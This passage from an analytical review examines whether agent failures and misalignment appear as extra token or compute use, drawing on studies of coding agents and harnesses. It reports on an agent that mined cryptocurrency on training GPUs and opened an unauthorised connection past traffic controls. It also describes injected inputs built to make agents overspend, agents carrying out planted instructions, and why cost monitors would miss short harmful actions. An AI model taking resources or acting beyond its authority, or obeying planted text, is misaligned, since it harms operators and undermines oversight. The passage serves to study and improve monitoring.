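In this example, failed runs use 2.6 times as many tokens as successful ones, close to the ratio of 2.7 that Ben Sghaier and colleagues found for Qwen Code. But on any given task in the example, a failed run uses no more tokens than a successful one.

The real data have the same structure. Nashid and colleagues scored each bug on how much the edits needed to fix it differed from one another and how widely they were spread through the program. Depending on the agent, the median score was 0.31 to 0.40 for the bugs it repaired and 0.45 to 0.47 for those it did not. The 12 bugs that none of the four agents repaired needed 5.7 separate edits on average, compared with 3.8 for the whole set.

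In the Qwen Code experiment, two runs of the same task on the same release had the same outcome 87.7 percent of the time. The overall success rate was 30.5 percent, so if the task made no difference, two runs would agree only about 58 percent of the time. The failed and successful runs must therefore come largely from different tasks, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues report the token gap between them without adjusting for this difference in tasks.

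Failed runs can also take longer because an agent stops once it finds a working fix, and otherwise usually carries on until it gives up or reaches a limit. For example, an agent might try a different sensible fix each time, with a 30 percent chance of success per attempt, under a harness that stops it after ten attempts. Its successful runs would take about three attempts on average, and its failed runs would always take ten. This agent never repeats itself or gets confused, so the high count is a consequence of failing and not evidence of what went wrong.

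Codex seems to behave somewhat like this, since its failed repairs lasted 22 minutes on average and its successful ones five. The time limit also affects the size of the gap. Ben Sghaier and colleagues stopped every run after 600 seconds. A longer limit would have let failed runs use more resources, but it might also have turned some of them into successes with high resource use.

A different stopping rule can make failed runs appear to use few resources. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 26 coding tasks in which the agent develops one program over 5 to 15 rounds while the requirements change. The run ends the first time the program fails a round's tests, so an agent that fails in round two has had little chance to use many turns or tokens. To compensate, Shen and colleagues scale the turn and token counts of unfinished runs up to the full length of the task.

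For the same reason, a fair comparison of failing and passing runs in such a test has to use the same round for both. Even then, cause and effect are hard to separate, because the agent builds on its own earlier work. A long struggle in round five might have broken the program, or a poor decision in round two might have made round five longer and more likely to fail.

Average token use per agent doesn't show whether failed runs use more resources either. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest multi-round score of the 13 agents in Shen and colleagues' test, 54.0 out of 100, and wrote about 50,000 output tokens per task. Opus 4.6 wrote 734,000 and scored 44.0. Doubao-2.0 wrote the fewest, 18,500, and scored 1.9. Across all 13 agents, the rank correlation between score and output tokens is about 0.3, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few agents.

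### Four runs of the same task

Running the same agent on the same task several times removes task difficulty from the comparison. Bai and colleagues did this with eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Every model used the OpenHands harness and ran each task four times independently. For each model and task, they ranked the four runs from cheapest to most expensive, then used a regression to estimate how accuracy at each rank differed from accuracy at the cheapest.

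In their data, tasks that consumed more tokens had lower accuracy for every model. But when the researchers compared four runs of the same task, accuracy rose slightly from the run that used the fewest tokens to the run that used the second fewest, then levelled off. The run that used the most tokens was not clearly more likely to fail than the others. We would expect this contrast if task difficulty explains much of the link between token use and failure.

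The paper's main result is that accuracy levels off in the most expensive runs, but its introduction says accuracy falls at the highest costs, and so does an appendix that repeats the analysis with output tokens. Accuracy may therefore decline modestly in those runs.

The averages could also hide a stronger effect in some tasks. If a model always solves a task, or never does, its runs on that task can't be used to test whether resource use is related to success. Many of the 500 tasks are probably like this, since all eight models solved 230 of them and all eight failed another 100. Including such tasks in the average pulls the estimated effect towards zero. The ranking also ignores how much more one run used than another. The highest-ranked run in a set of four may have used only 5 percent more than the next one, so the analysis provides little evidence about runs that use ten times the usual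 amount.

Two effects may also offset each other. Agents that flounder use more resources and fail more often, but running extra tests before finishing also uses more resources and makes failure less likely. Bai and colleagues don't separate these kinds of resource use by outcome, so we can't tell from their data how large each effect is.

#### How much do identical runs differ?

According to the abstract, runs of the same task can differ by up to 30 times. In the results section, the most expensive of the four runs for a given model and task cost about twice as much as the cheapest, on average. The two figures could both be correct, because one is a maximum and the other an average. But the paper doesn't explain how the 30-fold figure was calculated, identify the task, or make clear whether the two runs came from the same model. The average is the better guide for deciding whether a bill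 is unusual.

Alier Forment and colleagues found similar variation when they ran each set-up three times. Among the runs that completed the task, the largest token count within a set-up was typically 1.5 times the smallest, and 5.4 times in the most variable set-up. One run can therefore use twice as many tokens as another by chance alone.

#### Repetition rises with cost

Bai and colleagues also counted how often an agent viewed or edited the same file again. These repeats were much more common in the runs of a task that used more tokens. They present this as an explanation for failures that use many tokens, but they grouped runs by token use, not by whether they succeeded. The result shows where the extra tokens went, but not that the runs with more repeats failed.

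Some of the increase is nearly automatic, because a run with more steps has more chances to return to the same file. Returning to a file is also an ordinary part of programming, as when an agent changes a function, runs the tests and changes it again. On the 230 tasks that every model solved, around half of all file actions by Qwen3-Coder, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi-K2 were repeats. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 made fewer repeats on the same tasks. A high rate of repetition can therefore be normal for a model that solves the task, and a threshold based on GPT-5's runs would flag successful runs by Kimi-K2.

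#### Tasks that defeat every model

Models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks they all failed than on the 230 they all solved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used under half a million more, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot reliably detect when they can't solve a task, so they keep exploring, retrying and rereading.

This comparison also involves different tasks, so it can't separate the effect of failure from that of difficulty. It is more useful for comparing models, because all of them faced the same 100 tasks and some used far more resources than others. However, Kimi-K2 also used the most resources overall, so part of its larger increase may reflect its generally higher use.

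Some of the 100 failures may not be the agents' fault. Ben Sghaier and colleagues drew their sample from the same 500 tasks, after excluding eight whose test environments rejected even the known correct fix. If those environments were also broken in Bai and colleagues' experiment, every run on those eight tasks would count as a failure however well the agent worked.

### Cases that go the other way

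Whether failed runs appear to use more resources than successful ones can depend on which tokens an observer counts. In the study of multi-part bugs, Claude Code's failed runs used 69 percent fewer new input tokens than its successful ones, an average of 245 compared with 799. But new input excludes cached text, which made up nearly all of what the model read. Failed runs read 110.5 percent more cached tokens, which works out to about 7.6 million on average compared with 3.62 million for successful runs. They also wrote 55 percent more output. A dashboard that showed only new input would make Claude Code's failed runs appear to use the fewest resources, although they cost almost twice as much in dollars.

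The share of waste is less closely tied to failure than the total is. When Zeng and colleagues applied their token-waste judge to Kimi-K3, they found that its reasoning was more wasteful in successful runs than in failed ones. Longer runs did not consistently have a higher share of waste, since useful work can grow along with padding. In their deletion tests on software repair, removing wasteful reasoning hardly changed the success rate, which fits the finding that such reasoning can accompany success.

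Single runs can differ even more from the average. In one run on Codex with the GitHub tool catalogue attached, the 27-billion-parameter model in Alier Forment and colleagues' experiment completed the task but repeated itself a good deal, using 2,418,828 tokens and 108 tool calls. On Tau, it completed the same task with 17,416 tokens. But when the researchers repeated the Tau set-up, one run failed after eight tool calls without an error message. The agent had opened a pull request and counted the files correctly, but it had not created the branch or applied the patch. A limit on resource use would not have caught this failure, though it would have stopped the successful Codex run.

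### What a high token count tells an observer

A run might use 600,000 tokens because of the task, the model or the harness as easily as because of a problem in the run, so an overseer who knows only the token count can't tell whether something went wrong. The table shows how much the task, the model and the harness can change resource use.

| What changes | Difference in tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
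| Nothing, the agent just repeats the task | About 2 times between the cheapest and most expensive of four runs | Bai and colleagues |
| The harness moves to its next release | 1.5 times, with the same success rate | Ben Sghaier and colleagues |
| A different harness runs the same task | Up to 20 times between medians | Alier Forment and colleagues |
| The agent gets a different task | About 7 million tokens between the cheapest and most expensive tasks | Bai and colleagues |

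The second row describes a Qwen Code update released one day after the previous version. The developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presented tool results to the model. Average consumption rose from 216,600 to 329,900 tokens per task, while the success rate stayed at 26 percent. An overseer who didn't know about the update might have suspected a problem with the agent.

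Even without a baseline, a high token count can help find failed runs. In the invented example with easy and hard tasks, flagging every run above 300,000 tokens would catch 80 of the 90 failures, and 80 percent of the flagged runs would be failures, compared with 45 percent of all runs. An overseer could use the flag to choose which results to check first. But the flag would only identify hard tasks, so it would not be evidence that the agent had behaved differently from usual.

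Adding a baseline changes the question to whether the run was expensive for its task. Ben Sghaier and colleagues used one to compare releases. With *m* for the tokens that a release used on a task and *m̄* for the average on that task over all releases and runs, they calculated

deviation = 100 · (*m* − *m̄*)/*m̄*

A value of +20 means that the release used 20 percent more than usual for that task. The average deviation across tasks ranged from 24.2 percent below the baseline in earlier releases to 19.6 percent above it in the latest ones. The success rate showed no significant trend over the same period. The harness had therefore become more expensive to run, which would have been hard to tell from individual bills without the adjustment.

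The same calculation would work for single runs, but it removes much of what made the raw count useful for predicting failure. In the invented example it removes everything, because every run costs exactly what its task usually costs. In Bai and colleagues' data, knowing that a run was the most expensive of four helps little in predicting whether it succeeded, but the agent is more likely to have gone back to the same files many times in that run. A run well above its baseline is therefore a reasonable place to look for repetition, which may be worth fixing to save money even if the task succeeded.

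The best baseline comes from earlier runs of the same task with the same model and harness, but an agent in everyday use mostly gets tasks that nobody has run before. Human estimates of difficulty are a poor replacement. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long each fix would take a developer, and these estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with token use. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7 percent used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

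The agents' own forecasts were not much better. Bai and colleagues let each model inspect the code and predict its token use before starting. The best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39. Every model tended to guess too low, so a monitor that raised an alarm whenever a run exceeded its forecast would flag most runs.

Even with a good baseline, a moderate excess can be due to chance. If the costs of repeated runs follow a lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve), the typical twofold difference between the most and least expensive of four runs implies that about 2 percent of ordinary runs will cost more than double the median for their task. This rough estimate is probably too low for the hardest tasks, since Bai and colleagues found that expensive tasks also varied most from run to run. At a company with 10,000 runs a day, about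 200 ordinary runs would exceed twice their baseline. Chance is a much less likely explanation for a run at ten times its baseline, but none of these studies reports how often such runs fail.

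## What makes an agent repeat itself or overspend?

When a run costs ten times its usual amount, the cause may be the model, the harness, a setting that someone chose, the environment, or input that an outsider designed to waste money. Several of these causes leave similar records. An agent that sends the same failing command five times may be ignoring the error message, or the harness may include a command that can never work. The surest way to identify the cause is to change one component, keep the others fixed and see whether the pattern disappears. Few studies have done this, so the evidence is better for some causes than for others.

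### How often repetition appears among failures

MAST, a taxonomy that researchers at UC Berkeley developed in 2025, sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types. Two directly concern waste. In step repetition, an agent redoes earlier steps without making progress, and in missed stopping conditions, it does not recognise that the task is complete. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents that investigate faults in cloud software, lists step repetition at 15.7 percent of all labelled failures, the largest share of any type, and missed stopping conditions at 12.4 percent. The paper presents these percentages as results from its own runs, but they are identical to those in the original MAST study, so they are not a second measurement. They are also shares of failures rather than runs, and one run can contain several failures.

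The paper has newer counts for three models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Step repetition was the most common failure type for each, with 86 instances for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. But it was common in successful runs too. For Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 71 percent of successful runs and 59 percent of failed ones, if the paper lists the figures in the order its wording suggests. Another failure type, in which the agent checks a wrong result and approves it, appeared in 66 percent of that model's failed runs and 14 percent of its successful ones.

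The ratio of the two rates shows how much each sign should change an overseer's estimate:

odds of failure after seeing the sign = odds before · (rate in failed runs / rate in successful runs)

Approving a wrong result multiplies an agent's odds of failure by about 4.7. Repeating steps makes little difference, multiplying the odds by about 0.8, or by 1.2 if the two figures behind that ratio are reversed. Part of this contrast comes from the definitions, because an agent that approves a wrong result has usually failed already.

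Most of the repeated tool calls in these runs happened because the agent made a call that failed, then sent it again without correcting the arguments. About 12 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's tool calls duplicated earlier ones. The researchers found no productive cases of an agent fetching the same data again to examine it in light of new evidence. That fits poorly with their suggestion elsewhere in the paper that repetition may be a natural part of exploring. Successful runs more likely contain so many repeats because a few failed calls do little harm if the agent eventually corrects them.

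Repetition and high token use don't always occur together either. In the paper's main experiment, GPT-OSS-120B, the more repetitive model, read an average of 230,000 input tokens per run, the fewest of four models, while Gemini 3 Flash read 5.4 million. Gemini was far better at finding the faulty component, scoring 74.3 compared with 5.7 for GPT-OSS-120B on a measure that looks at the majority of three runs. GPT-OSS-120B probably used fewer tokens because it investigated much less.

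The share of failures due to repetition also depends on how developers connect the agents. MAST is based on systems whose agents share a workspace and a coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep a private context and notes that step repetition, as MAST defines it, does not arise among them. Two of these agents could still both do the same work, but neither agent's record would contain a repeated step.

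### Models that carry on after finding the answer

Some agents keep going after they have finished the task. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, gave an agent a spreadsheet of company finances and asked for the average profit. The agent could read files, write files and run Python code, and it had at most ten turns. In one run, it computed the correct average in the first few turns, then kept rerunning the same code and getting the same number until it reached the limit. Yu and colleagues call this pattern operational hallucination, because the agent acts as if the work were unfinished. They count a run as a livelock, a state in which a system stays active without making progress, if it contains at least three identical tool calls in a row.

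They tested seven models on this task and on three others that the agent should have refused, such as deleting a patient's record for fun. The results below are for runs in which the agent went straight from a brief plan to using its tools.

| Task | Runs | Runs with a livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the average profit | 7 | 1 |
| Delete a patient's record | 7 | 3 |
| Two ethical dilemmas, such as inflating a profit figure to save jobs | 14 | 5 |

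Only Llama 3.1 looped on the legitimate task, and each model attempted that task just once in this condition, so the result can't show how common looping is. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier. Yu and colleagues call the study a pilot, but they also state that similar repetition appeared across multiple models on legitimate work, which their table doesn't support.

Eight of the nine livelocks occurred on tasks the agent should have refused, so losing track of finished work may be only part of the explanation. An agent asked to do something it has reason not to do might keep reading the same file because it neither completes the request nor ends the conversation.

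Yu and colleagues attribute the repetition to the loop around the model. The harness passes each result back as more text but keeps no authoritative record of what the agent has finished, so the agent can continue for as long as the model keeps outputting tool calls. This is plausible, but they did not test whether adding such a record would stop the repetition. They checked their proposed safeguard against recordings of unsafe actions, which are a different problem. Running every model at a temperature of 0 may also have contributed. At that setting, a model always chooses the most likely next word, and after it has repeated a call, the same call may again be the most likely.

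Waste is easiest to recognise when an agent repeats a call and gets the same result. A rule that detects repeated calls would catch it, and stopping the run would lose nothing if the agent had already recorded the answer.

### Models that lose a correct fix

Other agents find the right code and then undo their own progress. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang et al., 2026) examined 16,758 runs by coding agents and compared each with the project's actual fix, which shows what files and functions the agent needed to change. Its most detailed analysis covers 914 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, all using the SWE-Agent harness, in which the agent edited the right functions but still got the wrong result.

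In 39.7 percent of the 914 runs, the agent abandoned or damaged its earlier work, which Kim and colleagues call "coherence collapse". It accounts for 22.6 percent of all the failed SWE-Agent runs they analysed and takes two forms.

In *confused thrashing* (266 runs), the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits survived in the final version. In *near-correct corrupted* runs (97), an intermediate edit shared more than half its text with the real fix, and a later edit overwrote or broke it. In five of these, the agent had produced exactly the real fix before destroying it, and all five intermediate versions passed when the researchers ran the benchmark's tests on them. These five runs are only about 0.3 percent of the failures, but they show that an agent can fail by continuing to edit after it has a correct fix.

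Thrashing was more common in longer runs (rank correlation 0.34), partly because a run needs at least three edits to qualify. Damage to a nearly correct fix was unrelated to length (correlation 0.001). A monitor of steps or tokens might pick up some thrashing, but it would not help find runs where the agent damaged a nearly correct fix. Rules that flag repeated calls would do little better, because each edit contains different text.

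The evidence does not fully support the label "confused." Software assigned each run to a type according to the number of edits and how much of their text matched the real fix. A second researcher applied the same rule to 100 runs and largely agreed with the result (κ = 0.80 for three broad classes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This shows that people can apply the rule consistently, but not that the agent had lost track of its work. A programmer who tries three approaches and discards them all would also fit the rule.

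Models also differ in how many steps they take when nothing is obviously wrong. In the same harness, GPT-5 made 30.7 tool calls per task and solved 66.0 percent of the tasks, while Qwen3-Coder-480B made 50.3 calls per task and solved 61.2 percent. An overseer who switched from GPT-5 to Qwen3-Coder-480B would see tool calls per task rise by nearly two-thirds without any new fault.

### Faults in the harness

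To find out how much waste comes from the harness, Zeng and colleagues ran one model, Kimi-K3, on the same tasks and at the same level of reasoning effort in five harnesses: OpenCode, OpenClaw, OpenHands, Hermes and Kimi Code CLI. Any differences in behaviour therefore had to come from the harness or from chance.

Kimi-K3 wrote more than four times as much reasoning in one harness as in another. On the software bugs of SWE-bench Verified, the share of its visible output spent recovering from problems varied by about 20 percentage points across harnesses. In OpenHands, about 10 percent of the runs on the open-ended tasks of MCP-Atlas accounted for 73 percent of all turns. Harnesses with many repetitive or very long runs on one set of tasks also tended to have them on the other.

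Zeng and colleagues then read the harnesses' code and traced some of the waste to particular mistakes. Three harnesses, OpenCode, OpenClaw and Kimi Code CLI, started SWE-bench tasks in the wrong Python environment, which led to failed imports and repeated retries in many runs. Kimi Code CLI's tool description also listed a timeout value (the maximum time a command may run) that its runtime rejected. A model that followed the description got an error and had to make the call again, which would look in a trajectory as if the model couldn't use its tools.

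Harness faults of this kind tend to cause the same error in many unrelated tasks, often at the same stage of the run. Errors from the model's reasoning should vary more with the task. Broad features of a harness were less informative. OpenClaw gave the model many more tools than the other harnesses did, but its waste was only moderate. Harnesses with less waste did not consistently solve more tasks.

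The comparison also showed waste that the harness did not cause. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi-K3 often tried to write out the project's original fix from memory, then abandoned the result. It did this at nearly the same rate in every harness, but almost never on MCP-Atlas. Zeng and colleagues therefore attribute the behavior to the combination of model and task, so a better harness would probably not remove it.

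Some faults appear only when a particular model is used with a particular harness. Kim and colleagues found that in SWE-Agent, Qwen3-235B's calls to the command for submitting finished work succeeded only 26.5 percent of the time, while the other six models' calls succeeded at least 93 percent of the time. The command evidently worked, and Qwen3-235B had no trouble with the command for viewing files. An investigator might have blamed the harness after looking at that model alone, or missed the problem by looking only at the model's reasoning.

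A redesigned harness can also improve results while increasing token use. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* moved decisions such as which component to examine next from the model to ordinary software, which also limited how often the agent could return to the same component. GPT-5.1's score for finding the faulty component rose from 8.6 to 86.1, and its input rose from 779,000 to 1.84 million tokens per run. Describing the same procedure in the model's instructions, without software to enforce it, helped much less. The paper does not report how often agents repeated themselves in the new design, so the gain in accuracy can't be attributed to less repetition.

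### Settings that raise the bill

An agent may also use more resources because someone set its reasoning effort higher. Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi-K3 on the same tasks with reasoning effort ranging from none to the maximum.

| Change in effort | Change in tokens used | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| None to low | 1.48 million fewer | Slightly better |
| Low to high | 0.99 million more | From 69.7% to 78.4% |
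| High to maximum | 0.80 million more | No measurable gain |

The first row shows that a setting meant to save money can increase spending. On SWE-bench Verified and the retail tasks of τ²-bench, switching reasoning off made the model write about 12 times as much in its replies and tool calls as it did at low effort.

On tasks that the model solved at both high and maximum effort, the maximum setting cost 1.62 times as much, but the share of waste rose only from 23.7 to 24.9 percent. Most of the extra reasoning looked useful to the judge, even though it changed few outcomes. The record of such a run contains no error or loop, so the only way to see that the extra spending achieved nothing is to run the same tasks at a lower setting and compare the results.

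### An environment that makes success impossible

Zeng and colleagues' network experiment shows a more serious problem with using the share of waste as a signal. Agents that kept retrying without internet access wrote more in total, but the judge classed a smaller share of it as waste.

The fall in the share follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a normal run has *T* output tokens, of which *W* are waste, and losing the network adds *x* tokens, of which the judge marks a fraction *q*. The new share is

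(*W* + *qx*)/(*T* + *x*)

This is lower than the original share, *W*/*T*, whenever *q* is smaller than *W*/*T*. For example, if a run of 10,000 tokens contains 1,800 tokens of waste, its share is 18 percent. If the agent then writes another 10,000 tokens of retries and the judge marks 5 percent of them as waste, the share falls to 11.5 percent. The run looks more efficient by this measure, even though it has used twice as many tokens and has no better chance of success.

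The judge marked few of the retries because each one was a reasonable thing to try. That assessment becomes less accurate as the failures accumulate. Suppose that after a first failed download there is an even chance that the outage is temporary, and that if it is, each retry has a 50 percent chance of working. With *p* for the initial chance of a temporary outage and *s* for the chance that a retry then works, the probability that the outage is temporary after *n* failed retries is

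*p*(1 − *s*)ⁿ / (*p*(1 − *s*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*)

The first retry has a 25 percent chance of working. After three failures, the next has a chance of about 6 percent, and after five, about 1.5 percent. Repeating the same command therefore becomes harder to justify with each failure. A judge that checks only whether a call is a sensible response to the error will approve the sixth retry as readily as the first.

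Trying a different route is easier to justify than repeating a command, because a second server may be up when the first is down. But when the whole network is off, every route fails for the same reason. Many of the attempts also seem to fit the study's own definition of a detour, so the judge may have applied that category too narrowly. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their metric can miss this kind of inefficiency, because it detects removable text.

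For all six models in the study, failed runs generally had a higher share of waste in their visible text and tool calls than successful runs did. With the network off, however, the share fell because the agents were using more resources on work that could not succeed. A malfunction monitor based on the general pattern would wrongly count that fall as an improvement.

In this case, an overseer would learn more from the errors than from the judge's score. A long series of different commands that all fail to connect suggests that a resource is missing, and a test from outside the agent can confirm this within seconds. Zeng and colleagues recommend that the harness detect such limits, tell the model about them and end the run when progress is no longer possible. The task would still fail, but the run would use fewer resources.

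### Inputs designed to make an agent spend

An outsider can cause the same kind of spending on purpose. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that ranks common software risks, calls the risk *unbounded consumption* when a language-model application lacks proper limits on resource use. According to SC Media, it rose from tenth on OWASP's 2025 list to sixth on its 2026 list.

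An attacker with a stolen access key can send large numbers of requests at the owner's expense. A prompt that looks harmless can lead a reasoning model to think for far longer than the question needs. An attacker can also plant content in a source that an agent is likely to read, so that each result suggests more topics to investigate. The agent then follows its instructions to be thorough and keeps adding to its list of things to look up.

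Forcepoint, which sells data-security products, simulated this last attack on a research agent. Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls, costing $10. With a call budget, a limit on how far one topic could lead to another, and an automatic stop if the number of tasks grew suddenly, it made one call, costing $0.02. Both totals depend on Forcepoint's setup, which stopped the unlimited agent at 500 calls, assumed a price of $0.02 per call, and used a simulated look-up tool instead of a live website.

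The result shows that an agent can follow an expanding source for as long as its harness permits. It does not show how often this happens, and Forcepoint told SC Media that it had not yet seen a real case. One call is probably too few for useful research, so the comparison doesn't show whether an ordinary task could finish under the same limits. Forcepoint sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the risk.

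In OWASP's example of a long session, the agent rereads a growing history, so the cost of a turn climbs from about $0.001 at the start to about $0.50 by the hundredth turn. If the cost rises evenly, the whole session costs about $25. No single request is large enough to trigger a per-request limit, so only a running total would reveal the problem.

The calls an agent makes because of a hostile source can be hard to distinguish from those of a large but legitimate research task. They are all different, return new material, and follow logically from one another. A rule that flags repeated calls would miss them, and a judge that assesses one step at a time could approve them all, as with the retries in the network experiment. High spending doesn't prove there was an attacker, either. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports Forcepoint's view that a badly configured automation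 or a long session can produce the same runaway costs by accident.

In these attacks, the agent is still trying to do what its user asked, so its resource use is not evidence that it has a goal of its own. Determining whether an agent takes resources without authorisation requires separate evidence about what it used them for.

### Telling the causes apart

More than one cause can operate in the same run. A model that retries too readily will waste the most in an environment where nothing works, and a harness without a stopping rule will let it continue. The checks below therefore change or test one part at a time. Because runs with the same setup can differ twofold in cost by chance, each comparison needs several runs of each setup.

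| Cause | Typical trace | Check that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not stop after finishing | The correct result appears, followed by the same call and the same result | Verify the early result, then try another model in the same harness |
| The model damages its own work | Several different edits to one file, with a better version before the last | Run the tests on the earlier versions |
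| The harness has a fault | The same error in many unrelated tasks | Run the same model and tasks in another harness, or repair the fault and rerun |
| The effort setting is too high | Longer reasoning across all tasks, without more successes | Rerun the same tasks at a lower setting |
| The environment blocks the task | Varied attempts to reach one resource, all of which fail | Test the resource from outside the agent, then restore it and rerun |
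| An outsider supplies costly input | New calls that keep following from one source's content | Replace that source with a clean copy and rerun |

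## Does misaligned behaviour show up as extra resource use?

Almost all the wasteful agents described so far were trying to do what the user asked. There are also reasons to expect an agent that competently pursues a different goal to use extra resources, and some agents have used computing power or money that nobody gave them. But in the two best-known cases, no published account says that an unusual bill led to the discovery. In the main experiment on the question, agents mostly took resources to finish the assigned task rather than to serve a goal of their own.

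### Why another goal should cost something

The simplest argument is that a second goal takes extra work:

cost of the run = cost of the task + cost of the second goal − cost of any work skipped

The last term is there because some misbehaviour saves effort, as when an agent exploits a loophole in a test instead of solving the problem. Even if the agent skips nothing, the second goal will stand out only if it costs a lot compared with the ordinary variation between runs. Suppose the cost of ordinary runs varies as in the earlier lognormal estimate. If the second goal multiplies the cost by *k*, a monitor that knows the usual cost of the task has

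AUROC = Φ(ln *k* / (σ√2))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the cost, about 0.34, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second goal that adds 10 percent to the cost gives an AUROC of 0.58, barely better than chance. One that adds 50 percent gives 0.80, and one that doubles the cost gives 0.93. A cost monitor might therefore catch a long side project but would usually miss a short one, such as copying a password file, however harmful it was.

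The other argument is based on instrumental convergence, which *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes as the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals. For example, an agent can't finish any task after someone shuts it down, and money or computing power helps with many tasks. A rational agent might therefore try to acquire resources even if its final goal has nothing to do with wealth.

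Philosophers dispute how much follows from this. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) cites one objection that such drives may dominate an agent's behaviour less than the standard argument suggests, and another that agents with different goals will also have reasons to pursue different intermediate goals. The argument also depends on the task. An agent cancelling an airline ticket has little use for a million dollars. If it acts only to complete the cancellation, it has reason to take extra money only when it lacks something that money can buy. On this version of the argument, agents should take extra resources mostly in runs where they are short of something.

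The two arguments also imply different traces. A second goal should raise the run's own resource use. An agent that acquires resources, however, may take them from someone else, so the extra use can appear on that person's account and leave the agent's own recorded use unchanged.

### Three things that a bill adds together

A high bill can include inefficient work on the task, extra work nobody requested, and unauthorized use of resources. Only the last two suggest that the agent was doing something other than what the user wanted.

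| Kind of spending | Example at the cancellation desk | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficient work | The agent opens the same reservation twice | The action is an attempt to do the task |
| Unrequested extra work | The agent cancels the ticket, then rewrites the customer's profile | The request gives no reason for the action |
| Resources taken without authority | The agent pays a fee from another department's account | The agent had no permission to use the resource |

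*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) explicitly distinguishes inefficient actions from off-task ones in agents that operate a computer through its screen. It counts an action as aligned if the action serves the user's instruction and not someone else's, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and could reasonably contribute to the task. An inefficient, exploratory or unsuccessful action can still meet all three conditions.

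The MisActBench dataset contains 2,264 actions from 558 runs, and three annotators labelled each action. They agreed closely (κ = 0.84), so people can label these actions reliably when they see the task and what came before. But the data can't show whether waste predicts misalignment, because another annotator had already removed uninformative steps such as waiting or clicking on empty parts of the screen, which are among the most obvious kinds of waste.

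The dataset can't show how common off-task actions are either. Of the 1,000 actions it labels as misaligned, 562 followed malicious instructions planted in the environment, 210 caused harm without an attacker and 228 were harmless but irrelevant. These proportions reflect how Ning and colleagues built the set: they collected runs in which attacks had succeeded and added deviations to ordinary runs. Their definition of misalignment is also wider than the one used here, because it includes harm from reasoning errors, which would count as malfunction.

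An agent can complete its task fully and still do work that nobody requested. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) adapted 89 command-line tasks so that the user's instruction left out essential information. They put that information somewhere the agent would probably look, such as a source file, next to an unrelated instruction, such as a request to create a marker file. A good agent would use the missing information and ignore the unrelated instruction.

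The researchers ran ten models in the same harness, three times per task. Cue use is the share of tasks an agent solved after seeing the missing information, counting only tasks it could solve with full instructions. Distraction resistance is the share of runs in which an agent saw the unrelated instruction and didn't carry it out. The alignment score is the product of the two. The table shows four of the ten models.

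| Model | Original tasks solved | Cue use | Distraction resistance | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| Qwen-3.6 35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 was the best at completing tasks but carried out the unrelated instruction in nearly three-quarters of the runs where it saw one. In many of these runs, agents also finished the user's task, so an outcome score would show a success. Writing one more file adds little to the resources used by a task that may run for many minutes. Mavali and colleagues found the extra work by checking whether the file or other trace existed, not by measuring resource use.

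These results are weak evidence that agents have goals of their own. The agents followed text that looked like part of the project, so they may have misjudged what the user wanted. This over-compliance lies between malfunction and misalignment, because the agent does the extra work competently but may mistake it for part of the job.

### ROME and the diverted GPUs

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes the case that best fits the prediction of extra resource use. It occurred while the team was training ROME, an open-source agent, with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. ROME wrote and ran code in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep an agent away from other systems.

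Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a misconfigured network or an intruder. When the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, they compared the times of the alerts with their training records. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused the traffic.

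According to the developers, the agent mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors (GPUs) assigned to training. In another instance, it opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine, and this connection could bypass controls on incoming traffic. No task prompt asked for either action, and neither was needed for the tasks.

The developers write that the mining took computing power from training and raised operating costs, but that their first signal came from security monitoring rather than training curves. They also screened the runs they collected as training data for endless loops and redundant operations, but they don't credit that screening with the discovery.

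A resource monitor might have missed the mining. A mining program needs only a command or two to start and then runs without further output from the model, so it adds almost nothing to the count of steps or tokens. A monitor of GPU activity would have a better chance of detecting it, but GPU use in this kind of training is already uneven. *Let It Flow* describes how most runs finish quickly while a few continue to the maximum length, leaving many processors underused. And if a company has already reserved the GPUs, mining on them may slow the training without adding to the bill.

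#### Was the mining a means to an end?

The developers call the mining and the outside connection "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning, a phrase that combines two different explanations. If the mining was instrumental, the agent mined because it expected money or computing power to help it reach a goal. If the mining was a side effect, it served no goal and may have happened because the agent tried out many commands during training, some of which it had seen in text about servers.

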